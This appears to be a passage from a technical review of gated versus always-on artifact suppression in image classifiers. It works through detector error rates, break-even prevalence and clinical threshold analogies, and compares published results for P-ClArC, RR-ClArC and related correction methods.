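An oracle gate has an FPR and an FNR of zero. It never alters a clean input, so its clean accuracy equals the uncorrected model's, however badly the artifact direction overlaps with valid features. Its overall gain is p × B, which can still be negative, as it would have been for VGG16 on the green-box birds.

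Chai and colleagues added known artifacts to the virtual-reality recordings and compared a trained gate with a near-oracle repair, which used the artifacts' exact positions and filled in the affected stretches by interpolation. The near-oracle repair raised the accuracy of the classifier that gained most by 3.32 points, while the trained gate raised it by 1.16 points (95% confidence interval −1.13 to 3.31). Part of the gap may come from the difference in repair methods rather than from detection. For another classifier, repair at the exact positions made no measurable difference (−0.29 points).

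With gating, the loss in clean accuracy is the false positive rate (FPR) multiplied by the average accuracy loss on the clean images that are flagged, so clean accuracy alone can't show how large each factor is. On the skin photographs, VGG16 lost 0.3 points of clean accuracy with the detector gate and 15.7 points with always-on suppression. If the loss on flagged images matched that 15.7-point average, the detectors flagged about 1.9% of clean images. An FPR of about 0.6% would produce the same overall loss if the loss on flagged images were three times the average.

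Correcting for more artifacts raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten detectors that err independently, each with a 5% false positive rate, would flag 40% of clean images for at least one artifact.

### Ten thousand images

Suppose a clinic classifies 10,000 skin photographs. Let D be 16 points and B be 37 points, the rounded effects of always-on suppression on VGG16 in 2024. Assume for now that suppression affects flagged and unflagged images equally. The detector has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, both chosen for illustration.

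At 10% prevalence, 1,000 photographs have the artifact and 9,000 don't. Compared with the uncorrected network, always-on suppression gains 370 correct answers on the photographs with the artifact and loses 1,440 on the clean ones, a net loss of 1,070. With the gate, suppression gains 333 correct answers on the 900 photographs it correctly flags and loses 72 on the 450 clean ones it flags by mistake, a net gain of 261.

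Suppression might hurt the flagged clean photographs more than average if they resemble the artifact. If it hurts them three times as much as the average, the loss on them rises to 216 and the net gain falls to 117.

At 1% prevalence, only 100 photographs contain the artifact. The gate gains 33 correct answers on the 90 it catches, but it now flags 495 clean photographs and loses 79 correct answers there. That is a net loss of 46, so the clinic would do better to leave the network alone. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but there are fewer artifacts to catch and more clean photographs to flag by mistake.

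The table gives the net change in correct answers per 10,000 photographs, relative to the uncorrected network.

| Prevalence | Always on | Gate (FPR 5%, FNR 10%) | Oracle gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1,547 | −46 | +37 |
| 10% | −1,070 | +261 | +370 |
| 50% | +1,050 | +1,625 | +1,850 |
| 90% | +3,170 | +2,989 | +3,330 |

At 90% prevalence the gate falls behind always-on suppression, because it misses 900 artifacts and has few clean photographs to protect.

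Missed artifacts can also cancel the benefit. With an FNR of 80% and a prevalence of 10%, the gate gains 74 correct answers and loses 72, a net gain of 2. An FNR that high is plausible. The detector gate recovered only about a fifth of the available gain for VGG16 on photographs with pasted reflections, which implies an FNR near 80% if the missed photographs would have gained as much as the caught ones.

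B is the least certain number in this example. It comes from photographs with pasted reflections, whereas in ordinary use the artifact may still appear with its usual class and point to the right answer. Always-on suppression did not raise VGG16's accuracy on the photographs with natural artifacts. If B is near zero or negative in a clinic, gating cannot raise overall accuracy there, even with a perfect detector.

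Comparing accuracy on inputs with and without artifacts does not measure B either. Chai and colleagues found that classifiers were 11.25 points more accurate on recordings that their gate changed little than on those it changed a lot, but within individual participants the difference was 0.07 points. Some people were harder to classify and also had recordings that the gate changed more. To measure B, researchers have to run the same inputs with and without suppression.

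### Treat everyone, test first or treat no one

Doctors face the same choice when they suspect a disease and have an imperfect test. They can treat every patient, treat those who test positive, or treat nobody. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review the standard method for choosing, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. It compares the expected outcomes of the three policies at each probability of disease. If D stands for the harm of treating a healthy patient and B for the benefit of treating a sick one, it gives two boundaries:

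Test threshold = FPR × D / (FPR × D + (1 − FNR) × B)

Test-treatment threshold = (1 − FPR) × D / ((1 − FPR) × D + FNR × B)

Doctors should treat nobody below the test threshold, test and follow the result between the test threshold and the test-treatment threshold, and treat everyone without testing above the test-treatment threshold. The two thresholds are the break-even conditions for gating, solved for p, assuming that harm and benefit do not depend on the test result.

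With the skin example's numbers, gating is the best of the three policies when prevalence is between 2.3% and 80.4%. Raising the FNR to 80% shrinks that range to between 9.8% and 33.9%. If instead suppression hurts flagged clean images three times as much as the average, the lower boundary rises from 2.3% to 6.7%.

The assumption of equal harm is more doubtful for suppression than for medicine. A blood test and a drug usually work through separate mechanisms, whereas R-ClArC's detector and projection use the same layer's activations.

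Without any test, doctors should treat when the probability of disease exceeds D / (D + B), the therapeutic threshold. The same threshold applies to a gate, which improves on the uncorrected network only if the detector's precision, the share of flagged images that contain the artifact, exceeds it. In the skin example the threshold is 30.2%. Precision is 67% at 10% prevalence, where 900 of 1,350 flagged images contain the artifact, but falls below the threshold to 15% at 1% prevalence, where 90 of 585 do.

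### The same identity in chemistry

In July 2026 a chemistry group derived a nearly identical formula for a different kind of correction. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, asked four language models for facts such as molecular formulas. A program compared each answer with a reference database. When they disagreed, it gave the model the reference value and asked again. The share of wrong answers after correction is

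e₁ = e₀ × (1 − r_d × r_p) + (1 − e₀) × φ × ρ

Here e₀ is the share of wrong answers before correction, r_d the share of wrong answers that the program flags, and r_p the share of those that the model then repairs. The share of right answers that the program flags by mistake is φ, and ρ is the share of those that the model spoils on its second attempt. The reduction in errors is therefore

e₀ × r_d × r_p − (1 − e₀) × φ × ρ

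This equation has the same form as the one for the net gain from gated suppression, but e₀ replaces the prevalence, r_d replaces 1 − FNR, φ replaces the FPR, the repair success r_p replaces B(caught), and the break rate ρ replaces D(flagged). For molecular formulas, e₀ was 22%, r_d was 82% and r_p was 97%. If false alarms are ignored, the equation predicts a final error rate of 4.5%. The measured rate was about 4%.

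Polat and colleagues conclude that detection is the bottleneck, because the models repaired 80 to 97% of flagged errors on every type of question, while the share of errors the program detected varied from 19 to 94%. That conclusion does not carry over to artifact suppression, where repair is much weaker. Their program supplies the correct answer, but suppression only removes a misleading signal, and the network must still find the answer from what remains. Even in the favourable VGG16 result, where accuracy on photographs with reflections rose from 20.1% to 56.8%, suppression repaired a net 46% of the errors.

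One of their additional experiments comes closer to suppression. They added a detector that flagged an answer when repeated samples from the same model disagreed, and they gave the model no reference value. For formation energies (the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements), the detector raised the share of errors caught from 19% to about 94%. The error rate did not fall, because the models repaired only 46% of what the detector flagged and false alarms were common. For one model, the detector flagged 94% of the correct values.

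The identity also implies that gated correction can only hurt a model that makes almost no errors, since the first term vanishes. Two leading models answered every question about physical constants correctly before correction, and afterwards scored 97.1% and 94.3%. These drops were not statistically significant, but all came from false flags on correct answers. A confidence threshold that the researchers had added to prevent such flags stopped none of them, but correcting an outdated reference value eliminated them.

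Correction fixed five answers and broke seven for crystal symmetry groups, where 5.8% of answers were initially wrong. For molecular formulas, where errors were common, it fixed 86 and broke six.

The chemistry program detects wrong answers, so flagging an error can help but cannot make that answer worse. An artifact detector instead responds to a band-aid, which may be present when the network's answer is right. Suppression can therefore make correct answers wrong on inputs with the artifact too, which is how B can become negative.

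### Why detector accuracy is not enough

The formulas require the FPR and FNR separately, but Bareeva and colleagues published only held-out accuracy, which mixes the two. If q is the share of artifact images in the held-out set,

accuracy = q × (1 − FNR) + (1 − q) × (1 − FPR)

On a balanced set (q = 50%), the VGG16 reflection detector's 93.4% accuracy could come from an FPR of 13.2% with no missed artifacts, or from an FNR of 13.2% with no false alarms. At 1% prevalence in the skin example, gating with a detector whose only errors are false alarms would lose 172 correct answers per 10,000, while gating with one whose only errors are missed artifacts would gain 32.

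The held-out set may not have been balanced, since the researchers only capped the ratio of the two groups at five. With one artifact image for every five clean ones, 93.4% accuracy would allow an FNR of up to 39.6%. The researchers could have measured both error rates on the same held-out images by counting the errors in each group.

AUROC, the other common measure, has a different weakness. It measures only ranking and does not depend on prevalence, so it doesn't show where the threshold lies or how often the detector fires. Chai and colleagues' detector had a median AUROC of 0.94 on benchmark recordings in which experts had marked the artifacts, but its average estimated probability of an artifact was typically about three times the share the experts had marked. In 57.4% of the benchmark windows, an ideal correction would have left one classifier's features unchanged, but the gate changed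 them in all of those windows.

Precision depends on prevalence, so it can change when a detector moves to new data even if the FPR and FNR stay the same. At one strict threshold, Chai and colleagues' detector had 80% precision on the benchmark, where artifacts made up 10.75% of the signal. They used it to estimate how much of the virtual-reality signal was contaminated, and got 4.64% by assuming the precision carried over and 2.88% by assuming the error rates did. If the lower estimate is right, only about half of the virtual-reality signal the detector flagged was contaminated.

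### Setting the threshold

A detector gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FNR, so the threshold should depend on how harmful each error is. If an image with a given score has probability q of containing the artifact, suppression gains q × B on average and loses (1 − q) × D. The detector should therefore flag the image when q exceeds D / (D + B), which is 30.2% in the skin example.

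The probability q that an image contains the artifact depends on prevalence as well as on the detector's score. Suppose a score is ten times as common among artifact images as among clean ones. At 10% prevalence, an image with that score has a 53% chance of containing the artifact, and the gate should apply suppression. At 1% prevalence the chance is 9%, and the gate should leave the image's processing unchanged.

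A stricter threshold can therefore turn the gate's net loss at 1% prevalence into a net gain. If raising the threshold lowers the FPR from 5% to 0.5% and raises the FNR from 10% to 40%, the net result at 1% prevalence changes from −46 to +14. At 10% prevalence, the same change reduces the net gain from 261 to 215.

Developers of other gated systems already reason this way, though mostly without a formula. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers language models from plain refusals towards safe alternatives. Its gate runs on every request, including many harmless ones, so its designers chose the most precise of three versions. A single-layer version fired on nearly all inputs in one model.

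No published study of artifact suppression appears to vary the detector's threshold and report accuracy on both clean and artifact inputs. The closest is *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which presents a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against images that an attacker has subtly altered to cause errors. It reports accuracy for thresholds from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.4. As the threshold rose, accuracy increased on clean images and gradually fell on attacked ones.

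The researchers then set the threshold at 1.93, the 95th percentile of scores on held-out clean ImageNet images, and kept it for every other dataset and attack. This fixes the FPR at 5% on the held-out images, no matter how common attacks are or how much harm each error does. The skin example shows that an FPR of 5% can be too high when few inputs need correction.

Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, varied how many predictions they corrected. They applied LEACE, a method that erases a concept such as gender from a network's activations, only to the predictions it would change most. Their score combines accuracy with fairness, which they define as equal rates of correct classification across groups.

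On short biographies of nurses and surgeons, the uncorrected classifier scored 93.5, and erasing gender from all of them lowered this to 72.8. Correcting only the top 5%, 10% and 15% of predictions gave 93.3, 90.3 and 86.3, so the score fell as more predictions were corrected. Correcting a random 15% gave 91.1, which suggests that the rule selected predictions that erasure harms more than average. On a balanced set of tweets labelled by mood, with the author's ethnicity as the concept to erase, the score rose from 70.7 without correction to 75.4, 78.2 and 79.8 at the same three percentages. Correcting every prediction gave 76.5.

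The best setting therefore differed between the two tasks. The combined score can stay level while accuracy falls and fairness rises, so it does not show the trade-off at each setting. Kuzmin and colleagues report accuracy and fairness separately only for the setting they selected on validation data. At that setting, accuracy on the biographies fell from 96.7% to 92.0%, and fairness rose from 90.4 to 94.5.

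Measuring D on the wrong clean inputs would also mislead anyone who chose a threshold by the formula. *SpeechGuard* (2026) describes a speech recognition defence that passes suspicious recordings through a network meant to remove an attacker's hidden signal. Because the defence accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks, the paper also tests the network on 1,000 clean recordings. Accuracy fell by no more than 10%, except when the attacker's signal was random noise. This estimates D for clean recordings in general, but the harm from false alarms is D(flagged), which covers only the clean recordings that the detector mistakes for attacks.

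### Who bears the errors

The two kinds of detector error affect different patients. In the skin example at 10% prevalence, false alarms lead to 72 fewer correct answers among patients whose photographs contain no artifact. Missed artifacts lead to 37 fewer among patients whose photographs contain one, because suppression would have corrected 37 of the 100 cases the gate missed. Moving the threshold reduces errors in one group and increases them in the other.

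False alarms also concentrate on clean inputs that look unusual to the detector. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) studied a detector of flaws in microscope slides that was trained only on normal tissue. A preprocessing step had excluded normal tissue with large clear spaces from the training data, so the detector flagged such tissue as an artifact. Replacing that step removed most of the false alarms on new clean slides without making the detector less sensitive, although the researchers could not confirm the effect across medical centres. An average false positive rate would not show that most of the false alarms came from one type of healthy tissue.

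Pale skin could play the same role in dermatology, since clean photographs of it lie far along ResNet18's artifact direction for reflections. It is unknown whether the reflection detector flags pale skin more often, because the detector uses different weights from that direction and no one has published its false alarms by skin tone.

Counting correct answers also treats all mistakes as equally serious. A missed melanoma is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so a clinic might measure B and D in expected harm instead, which would move every break-even point above. Treatment thresholds for tuberculosis show how large such shifts can be. In a study of patients with HIV that de Rooij and colleagues review, doctors' decisions implied that they would treat an unstable hospital patient at a 3.4% probability of tuberculosis, but a stable one only at 79.6%.

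Doctors do not always weigh the two errors as the formula does. Calculations from the harms and benefits of treating tuberculosis put the treatment threshold at about a 2 to 3% probability of disease, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50%. One explanation de Rooij and colleagues consider is that physicians give more weight to harm from unnecessary treatment than to harm from untreated disease. A clinic that gave similar weight to diagnoses spoiled by suppression would increase D and choose a stricter gate.

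## The case for repairing the direction or the model instead

The harm that suppression does to an image depends on how much the network relies on the artifact direction (w·v) and how far the image lies from the clean mean along that direction. A gate limits how many images are affected but changes neither factor. A third view is that researchers should reduce the factors themselves, either by finding a direction along which clean images barely differ or by training the network until w·v is close to zero.

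### Damage to correctly flagged images

A gate does nothing for the images that it is right to flag. When a detector reports one artifact, R-ClArC applies exactly the projection that P-ClArC would apply, as Bareeva and colleagues define it. Suppose the artifact adds s × v to the activations a₀ that the image would have had without it. The projection then gives

h(a₀ + s v) = a₀ − v vᵀ(a₀ − z) = h(a₀)

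The artifact's strength s has dropped out, as intended. But P-ClArC would also produce h(a₀) for the same image without the artifact. So if always-on suppression would make the answer wrong for the clean version, gated suppression also makes it wrong for the flagged one.

In the two-neuron example, the network labels a mole malignant when the second neuron exceeds the first by more than 2. A band-aid and very pale skin each raise the first neuron by 4. A benign mole on very pale skin with a band-aid has activations (9, 5), and the network labels it benign. The detector correctly detects the band-aid. Removing only the band-aid's effect would give (5, 5), which is still labeled benign, but the projection also removes the effect of the pale skin. This moves the activations to (1, 5), and the label changes to malignant.

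The 2025 medical tests suggest how large such damage can be, because they planted one artifact per dataset and used accurate detectors. With gated suppression, ResNet50 and VGG16 scored 5 to 27 points lower on images with the artifact than the uncorrected networks scored on clean images. Some of that gap may come from traces of the artifact that the projection missed. Retraining closed 3 to 16 points of the gap, so at least that much was recoverable.

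A gate can also hide a bad projection from ordinary tests. With the detector gate, the ResNet18 trained on green-box birds scored 97.6% on clean birds and 97.0% on green-box birds. But the projection assigns nearly every bird to class 0, which is apparently the true class of every green-box bird in the test set, so the gated network would probably mislabel any class 1 bird beside a green box. Only the test without the gate, where the projection scored 40.1% on clean birds, reveals this fault. That test is worth running even for a system that will always use a gate.

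### Separating the artifact from other concepts

Researchers usually estimate each concept's direction separately, so concepts that often appear together can end up with similar directions. Erogullari and colleagues estimate all the directions together and add a penalty for overlap:

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how badly the directions reconstruct the activations from the concept labels, as in the pattern method. C is a matrix with one direction per row, and I is the identity matrix. If every direction has length 1, each entry of CCᵀ is the cosine similarity of two directions, so the penalty is zero when all the directions are at right angles to each other. Two directions with a similarity of 0.6 add 2 × 0.6² = 0.72.

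The weight α sets how much separation matters relative to accuracy. A very large α would produce perfectly separated directions that no longer point at their concepts. Erogullari and colleagues tried 21 values on a VGG16 network trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. With α between 0.0001 and 1, the directions reached right angles to one another and distinguished images with a concept from images without it slightly better on average than before. Individual directions could still get worse. In a related run, the direction for "pale skin" improved most and the one for "young" deteriorated most.

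They then tested the directions on an artifact. They trained a VGG16 network to recognise blonde hair in photographs, after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blonde class and 0.5% of the other. They also drew a white box on half the photographs with a timestamp and on 10% of those without one, so that the two marks would overlap in the network. One test set had no planted marks, and the other had a timestamp on every photograph.

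The uncorrected network did well on clean photographs and poorly on timestamped ones. P-ClArC with the ordinary pattern direction raised accuracy only slightly on timestamped photographs and lowered it significantly on clean ones. With the orthogonalised direction, P-ClArC performed well on both. Applying the ordinary direction only to flagged photographs could have preserved accuracy on clean ones, but it could not have increased the slight gain on timestamped ones.

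How far this result extends depends on why the ordinary direction was so bad. The clean test photographs contained no white boxes, so overlap with the box can hardly explain the loss on them. Hair colour is a likelier cause. If the two classes were equally large, about 99% of the timestamped photographs would show blonde hair, compared with 38% of the rest. Subtracting one group's mean activations from the other's would then capture much of the difference between blonde and other hair, which the network needs for its task. Estimating the direction from photographs of a single class, as Delzer and Bender advise, should remove that overlap without any penalty, but the experiment did not include such a direction.

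The penalty also changes only the estimated direction, so it cannot separate concepts that the network encodes along overlapping directions. Suppose an artifact adds (4, 3) to two neurons and a valid feature raises only the second. An estimated artifact direction at right angles to the valid feature would be (1, 0). Projecting it out removes the 4 but leaves the 3, which affects later layers as the valid feature would. Projecting out the artifact's true direction, (4, 3), would remove the whole artifact, but also part of the valid feature in images that have it.

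The method separates an artifact only from concepts that someone has labelled. CelebA has 40 such labels, but a skin clinic would first have to label pale skin, hairs and anything else that might overlap with a reflection. A good score for each concept also doesn't prove that the concepts are separate. *From Isolation to Entanglement*, by Mueller, Lee and colleagues, makes this point about language models, where researchers typically evaluate concepts in isolation and implicitly assume that they are independent.

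### Training the network to ignore the direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced RR-ClArC, which reduces the network's reliance on the artifact. It continues training with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_CE + λ (∇ₐ f̃(a) · v)²

L_CE is the usual classification loss, f̃ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇ₐ f̃(a) measures how the output responds to small changes in each activation, and its dot product with v gives the response to a small step along the artifact direction. Squaring this product penalises both increases and decreases in the output. If f̃ is linear with weights w, the penalty is (w·v)². Once that reaches zero, the activation's position along v cannot affect the score, so projecting out v would not change it.

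RR-ClArC needs images labelled for the artifact, to estimate v, and ordinary training data with class labels, but not pixel-level masks of the artifact. All layers up to the one where v was estimated must stay frozen, since further training could change how they encode the artifact. In the 2023 experiments, ten epochs (passes through the training data) were enough, and each took about 20% longer than usual for VGG16.

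Dreyer and colleagues added artifacts to three of their four datasets. They brightened X-rays of children's hands, hid a message in the least significant bits of skin photographs, and put timestamps on ImageNet photographs of one fish, the tench. The fourth dataset, CelebA, already had an artifact, since collars are correlated with hair that is not blonde. Each cell below gives percent accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artifact.

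| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, always on | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, VGG16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Hand X-rays, ResNet18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Hand X-rays, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| Skin, ResNet18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
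| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

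Each experiment had only one artifact, so the table also gives the scores of an oracle gate that applies P-ClArC only to images with the artifact. These are the uncorrected network's scores on clean images and P-ClArC's scores on artifact images. On artifact images, RR-ClArC beats this gate in 11 of the 12 rows and ties in the other, with a median lead of 11 points. In four rows, P-ClArC scored lower on artifact images than the uncorrected network, so even an oracle gate would have lowered the scores on those images.

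The oracle gate does better on clean images, where RR-ClArC lost up to 5.5 points. Dreyer and colleagues expected some loss, because a network that stops responding to v also stops using any valid feature that lies along v. The more accurate remedy overall therefore depends on how common the artifact is. On the skin photographs, RR-ClArC would be more accurate than an oracle gate only if the artifact appeared in more than 19% of images for VGG16, 23% for ResNet18 and 11% for EfficientNet-B0. Real detectors make errors, which would lower these thresholds somewhat.

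Gating also had little clean accuracy to recover in eight of the rows, where always-on suppression lowered it by at most 1.1 points. In the other four rows, always-on suppression lowered clean accuracy by between 13 and 65 points.

RR-ClArC depends on a good direction as much as suppression does. Pahde and colleagues call an accurate estimate crucial, since the penalty otherwise trains the network to ignore something else. For the three planted artifacts, Dreyer and colleagues found that pattern directions best matched the true change in activations and gave the best accuracy on artifact images. Accuracy fell again when λ was too large. Training also did not always remove the reliance completely. In the ResNet18 trained on skin photographs, a small step along v raised the output for every artifact image before correction and for 76% of them afterwards. About 50% would indicate no reliance.

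### A reproducibility study with very little data

Dreyer and colleagues had plenty of images. Delzer and Bender's 2026 study tested the same methods where biased classifiers are hardest to correct, with few images and an artifact that almost always goes with the class. Most datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, each class had its own value of the artifact in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly split and the other was skewed. The rarest combination of class and artifact then had eight training images and two validation images.

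The artifacts were the background brightness behind a red square, the opacity of a watermark on smiling faces, gender in a test for blonde hair, the colour cast of microscope slides from two hospitals, and the size of ovarian follicles. Only the follicle data kept its natural distribution. Several of these features are present to some degree in every image, so there are no clean images on which to measure a loss of accuracy and no obvious images for a gate to leave alone. The results below are therefore averages, in percent, over the four combinations of class and artifact.

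One study compared five corrections of a ResNet18. Its version of P-ClArC added further training after the projection, which the basic method does not include. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Group DRO retrains the whole network, giving extra weight to the groups where it performs worst.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If the class is the same, the network must have responded to something irrelevant, and the altered image joins the training set with its original label. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but in this study it was a second network trained on unbiased data.

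| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 |
| Blonde, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
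| Blonde, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| Slides, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Slides, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 79.2 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 |

RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC on eight of the nine datasets, by 3.7 points on average, so its advantage also appears in tests run outside the group that invented it. The ranking of CFKD is less independent, since Bender helped to develop it. CFKD also benefited from an unbiased teacher and required the most computation of any method.

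These results assume correct artifact labels for the training and validation images, which every method except CFKD requires. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by heatmaps of what the network responded to. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, mostly by outlining the groups by hand. On the symmetric smiling faces, only 20% of the images that SpRAy placed in one of the rare groups belonged there.

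The poorer labels hurt RR-ClArC most. Its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the smiling faces and from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicles, where the uncorrected network reached 72.5%. P-ClArC's accuracy fell slightly on the faces, from 65.9% to 64.6%, and rose on the follicles, from 76.6% to 78.3%. On the smiling faces, RR-ClArC's main problem was the choice of settings, not the artifact direction. One of the 20 settings that scored best on the validation images would have done about as well as RR-ClArC did with correct labels, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose another. RR-ClArC is sensitive to its settings, and good ones did not transfer even between the two versions of a dataset.

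Gated suppression would need the same labels to train its detector. The study did not include R-ClArC, so it is unknown whether gated suppression would tolerate bad labels better than RR-ClArC.

### Why a better direction may not be enough

Part of the case for repair fails because a precise direction does not help when an artifact for one class is valid evidence for another, as in the zebra example from Bareeva and colleagues. Similarly, in Dreyer and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, suppressing the timestamp markedly lowered accuracy on clean images of classes that use similar features, such as digital clocks. Orthogonalising the direction would not prevent that loss, because a clock's digits are close to what the direction is meant to capture.

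RR-ClArC can avoid the zebra problem without a gate. Its penalty can apply to the output for a single class, so Dreyer and colleagues trained the network to ignore timestamps only when scoring "tench". The related classes kept their accuracy. When they applied the penalty to all classes, the loss of accuracy was similar to that from suppression. The zebra problem is therefore an argument against projecting a direction out for every class, but not against retraining in general.

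Bareeva and colleagues also object that retraining is often infeasible. It takes computing time, which matters most for large models, and requires data that the model's user may not have. Cleaning the data takes manual work and can introduce new biases, and partial retraining can strengthen shortcuts that nobody has labelled. For image classifiers of the size tested here, computing time is a minor obstacle. Lack of suitable data is a more serious one, and the 2026 study shows that a small, biased validation set can make retraining unreliable even when the training data is available. A gate avoids some of these problems, but it still needs labelled examples of the artifact and access to the network's activations.

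### Combining repair with a gate

R-ClArC's formula allows it to remove an artifact along an orthogonalised direction while keeping the same detector. The better direction would reduce the harm from each false alarm and make each correct detection more useful.

RR-ClArC could also be used with a gate. It freezes the layers up to the one where the artifact direction lies, so the original and retrained networks differ only in the later layers. A detector could use the shared activations to flag images, sending those through the retrained layers and all others through the original ones. With an oracle gate, the ResNet18 from the 2023 skin experiment would keep its original 81.8% on clean images and reach RR-ClArC's 71.2% on artifact images. RR-ClArC alone scored 78.5% on clean images, and P-ClArC with an oracle gate would score 59.9% on artifact images.

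These experiments did not test either combination. Erogullari and colleagues applied their directions to every image, and the 2025 medical tests compared gated suppression with RR-ClArC rather than combining them. In those tests RR-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by at most three points, so adding a gate would have recovered little. A gate would recover more where retraining lowered accuracy by four or five points, as it did for three of the twelve networks in 2023.

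## Whether detector errors fall on the inputs that suppression harms most

With a gate, the clean-accuracy loss equals the false positive rate (FPR) multiplied by D(flagged), the average loss on the clean images that the detector wrongly flags. If those images were a random sample of all clean images, gating with a 5% FPR would cause 5% of the loss from always-on suppression. But a detector flags a clean image because something in it resembles the artifact, and that resemblance may also make suppression change the image more than most. Supporters and critics of gating disagree first about how strongly false flags are linked to harm from suppression.

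### When the gate and the suppression share a direction

Detector errors are most closely linked to harm from suppression when the same direction is used to detect the artifact and to suppress it. P-ClArC moves an image by t = vᵀ(a − z), its position along the artifact direction relative to the clean mean. A gate could flag every image whose t exceeds a threshold. *Ensuring medical AI safety* uses a score of this kind to rank images for annotators searching for more examples of an artifact. A gate built on such a score would flag the clean images that lie furthest towards the artifact, and suppression moves those images a long way.

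A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that t is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for clean images and 3 for images with the artifact. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98, within the range of the planted image artifacts in the 2025 medical tests. Let the squared displacement t² stand in for the harm to a clean image. A threshold c then flags a share 1 − Φ(c) of clean images, and these carry the following share of all squared displacement:

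1 − Φ(c) + c φ(c)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function.

| Threshold | Clean images flagged | Their share of squared displacement | Artifact images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 40.1% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 26.1% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 30.9% |

At a threshold of 2, the average flagged clean image has 5.7 times the squared displacement of the average clean image. Lowering the threshold to 1 catches most of the missed artifacts, but the gate then flags 16% of clean images and leaves 40% of the squared displacement in place. Squaring gives extra weight to large displacements, but the flagged images' share of the total unsquared displacement is also well above their share of clean images, at 6.8% for a threshold of 2 and 30% for a threshold of 1.

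A shared direction also makes missed artifacts less harmful. At a threshold of 2, the artifact images the gate misses have an average t of 1.5, compared with 3.3 for those it catches. The missed images are 16% of all artifact images but account for 3.8% of their total squared displacement. If the rest of the network is linear, these are the images whose position along v distorts its output least.

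### From displacement to wrong answers

Displacing an image changes its label only if the image crosses a decision boundary, and the change does harm only if the original label was right.

In the same model, suppose that suppression spoils the answer for any clean image with t above 2.5. Always-on suppression would then spoil 0.6% of clean images. A gate with a threshold of 2 would flag all of them, so it would prevent none of the loss. If suppression instead spoils the answer for any clean image with t above 0.5, always-on suppression would spoil 31% of clean images and the gate 2.3%, so the gate would prevent 93% of the loss. The displacements are the same in both cases, and only the distance to the boundary differs.

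The harm from suppression also depends on an image's true class. An artifact pulls images towards one class, so a high t counts as evidence for that class, and suppression removes that evidence. A flagged clean image that belongs to the class therefore loses support for the right answer, while one from another class loses support for a wrong answer and may even have its prediction corrected.

Suppression can remove at most one correct answer per flagged image, so D(flagged) cannot exceed 100 points. This also limits how unequal the harm can be. Always-on suppression lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy by 59 points on the green-box birds, so false alarms there can do at most 1.7 times the average harm. Where it lowers clean accuracy by 16 points, they can do up to about six times the average harm. Concentrated errors therefore matter most where suppression does moderate harm overall.

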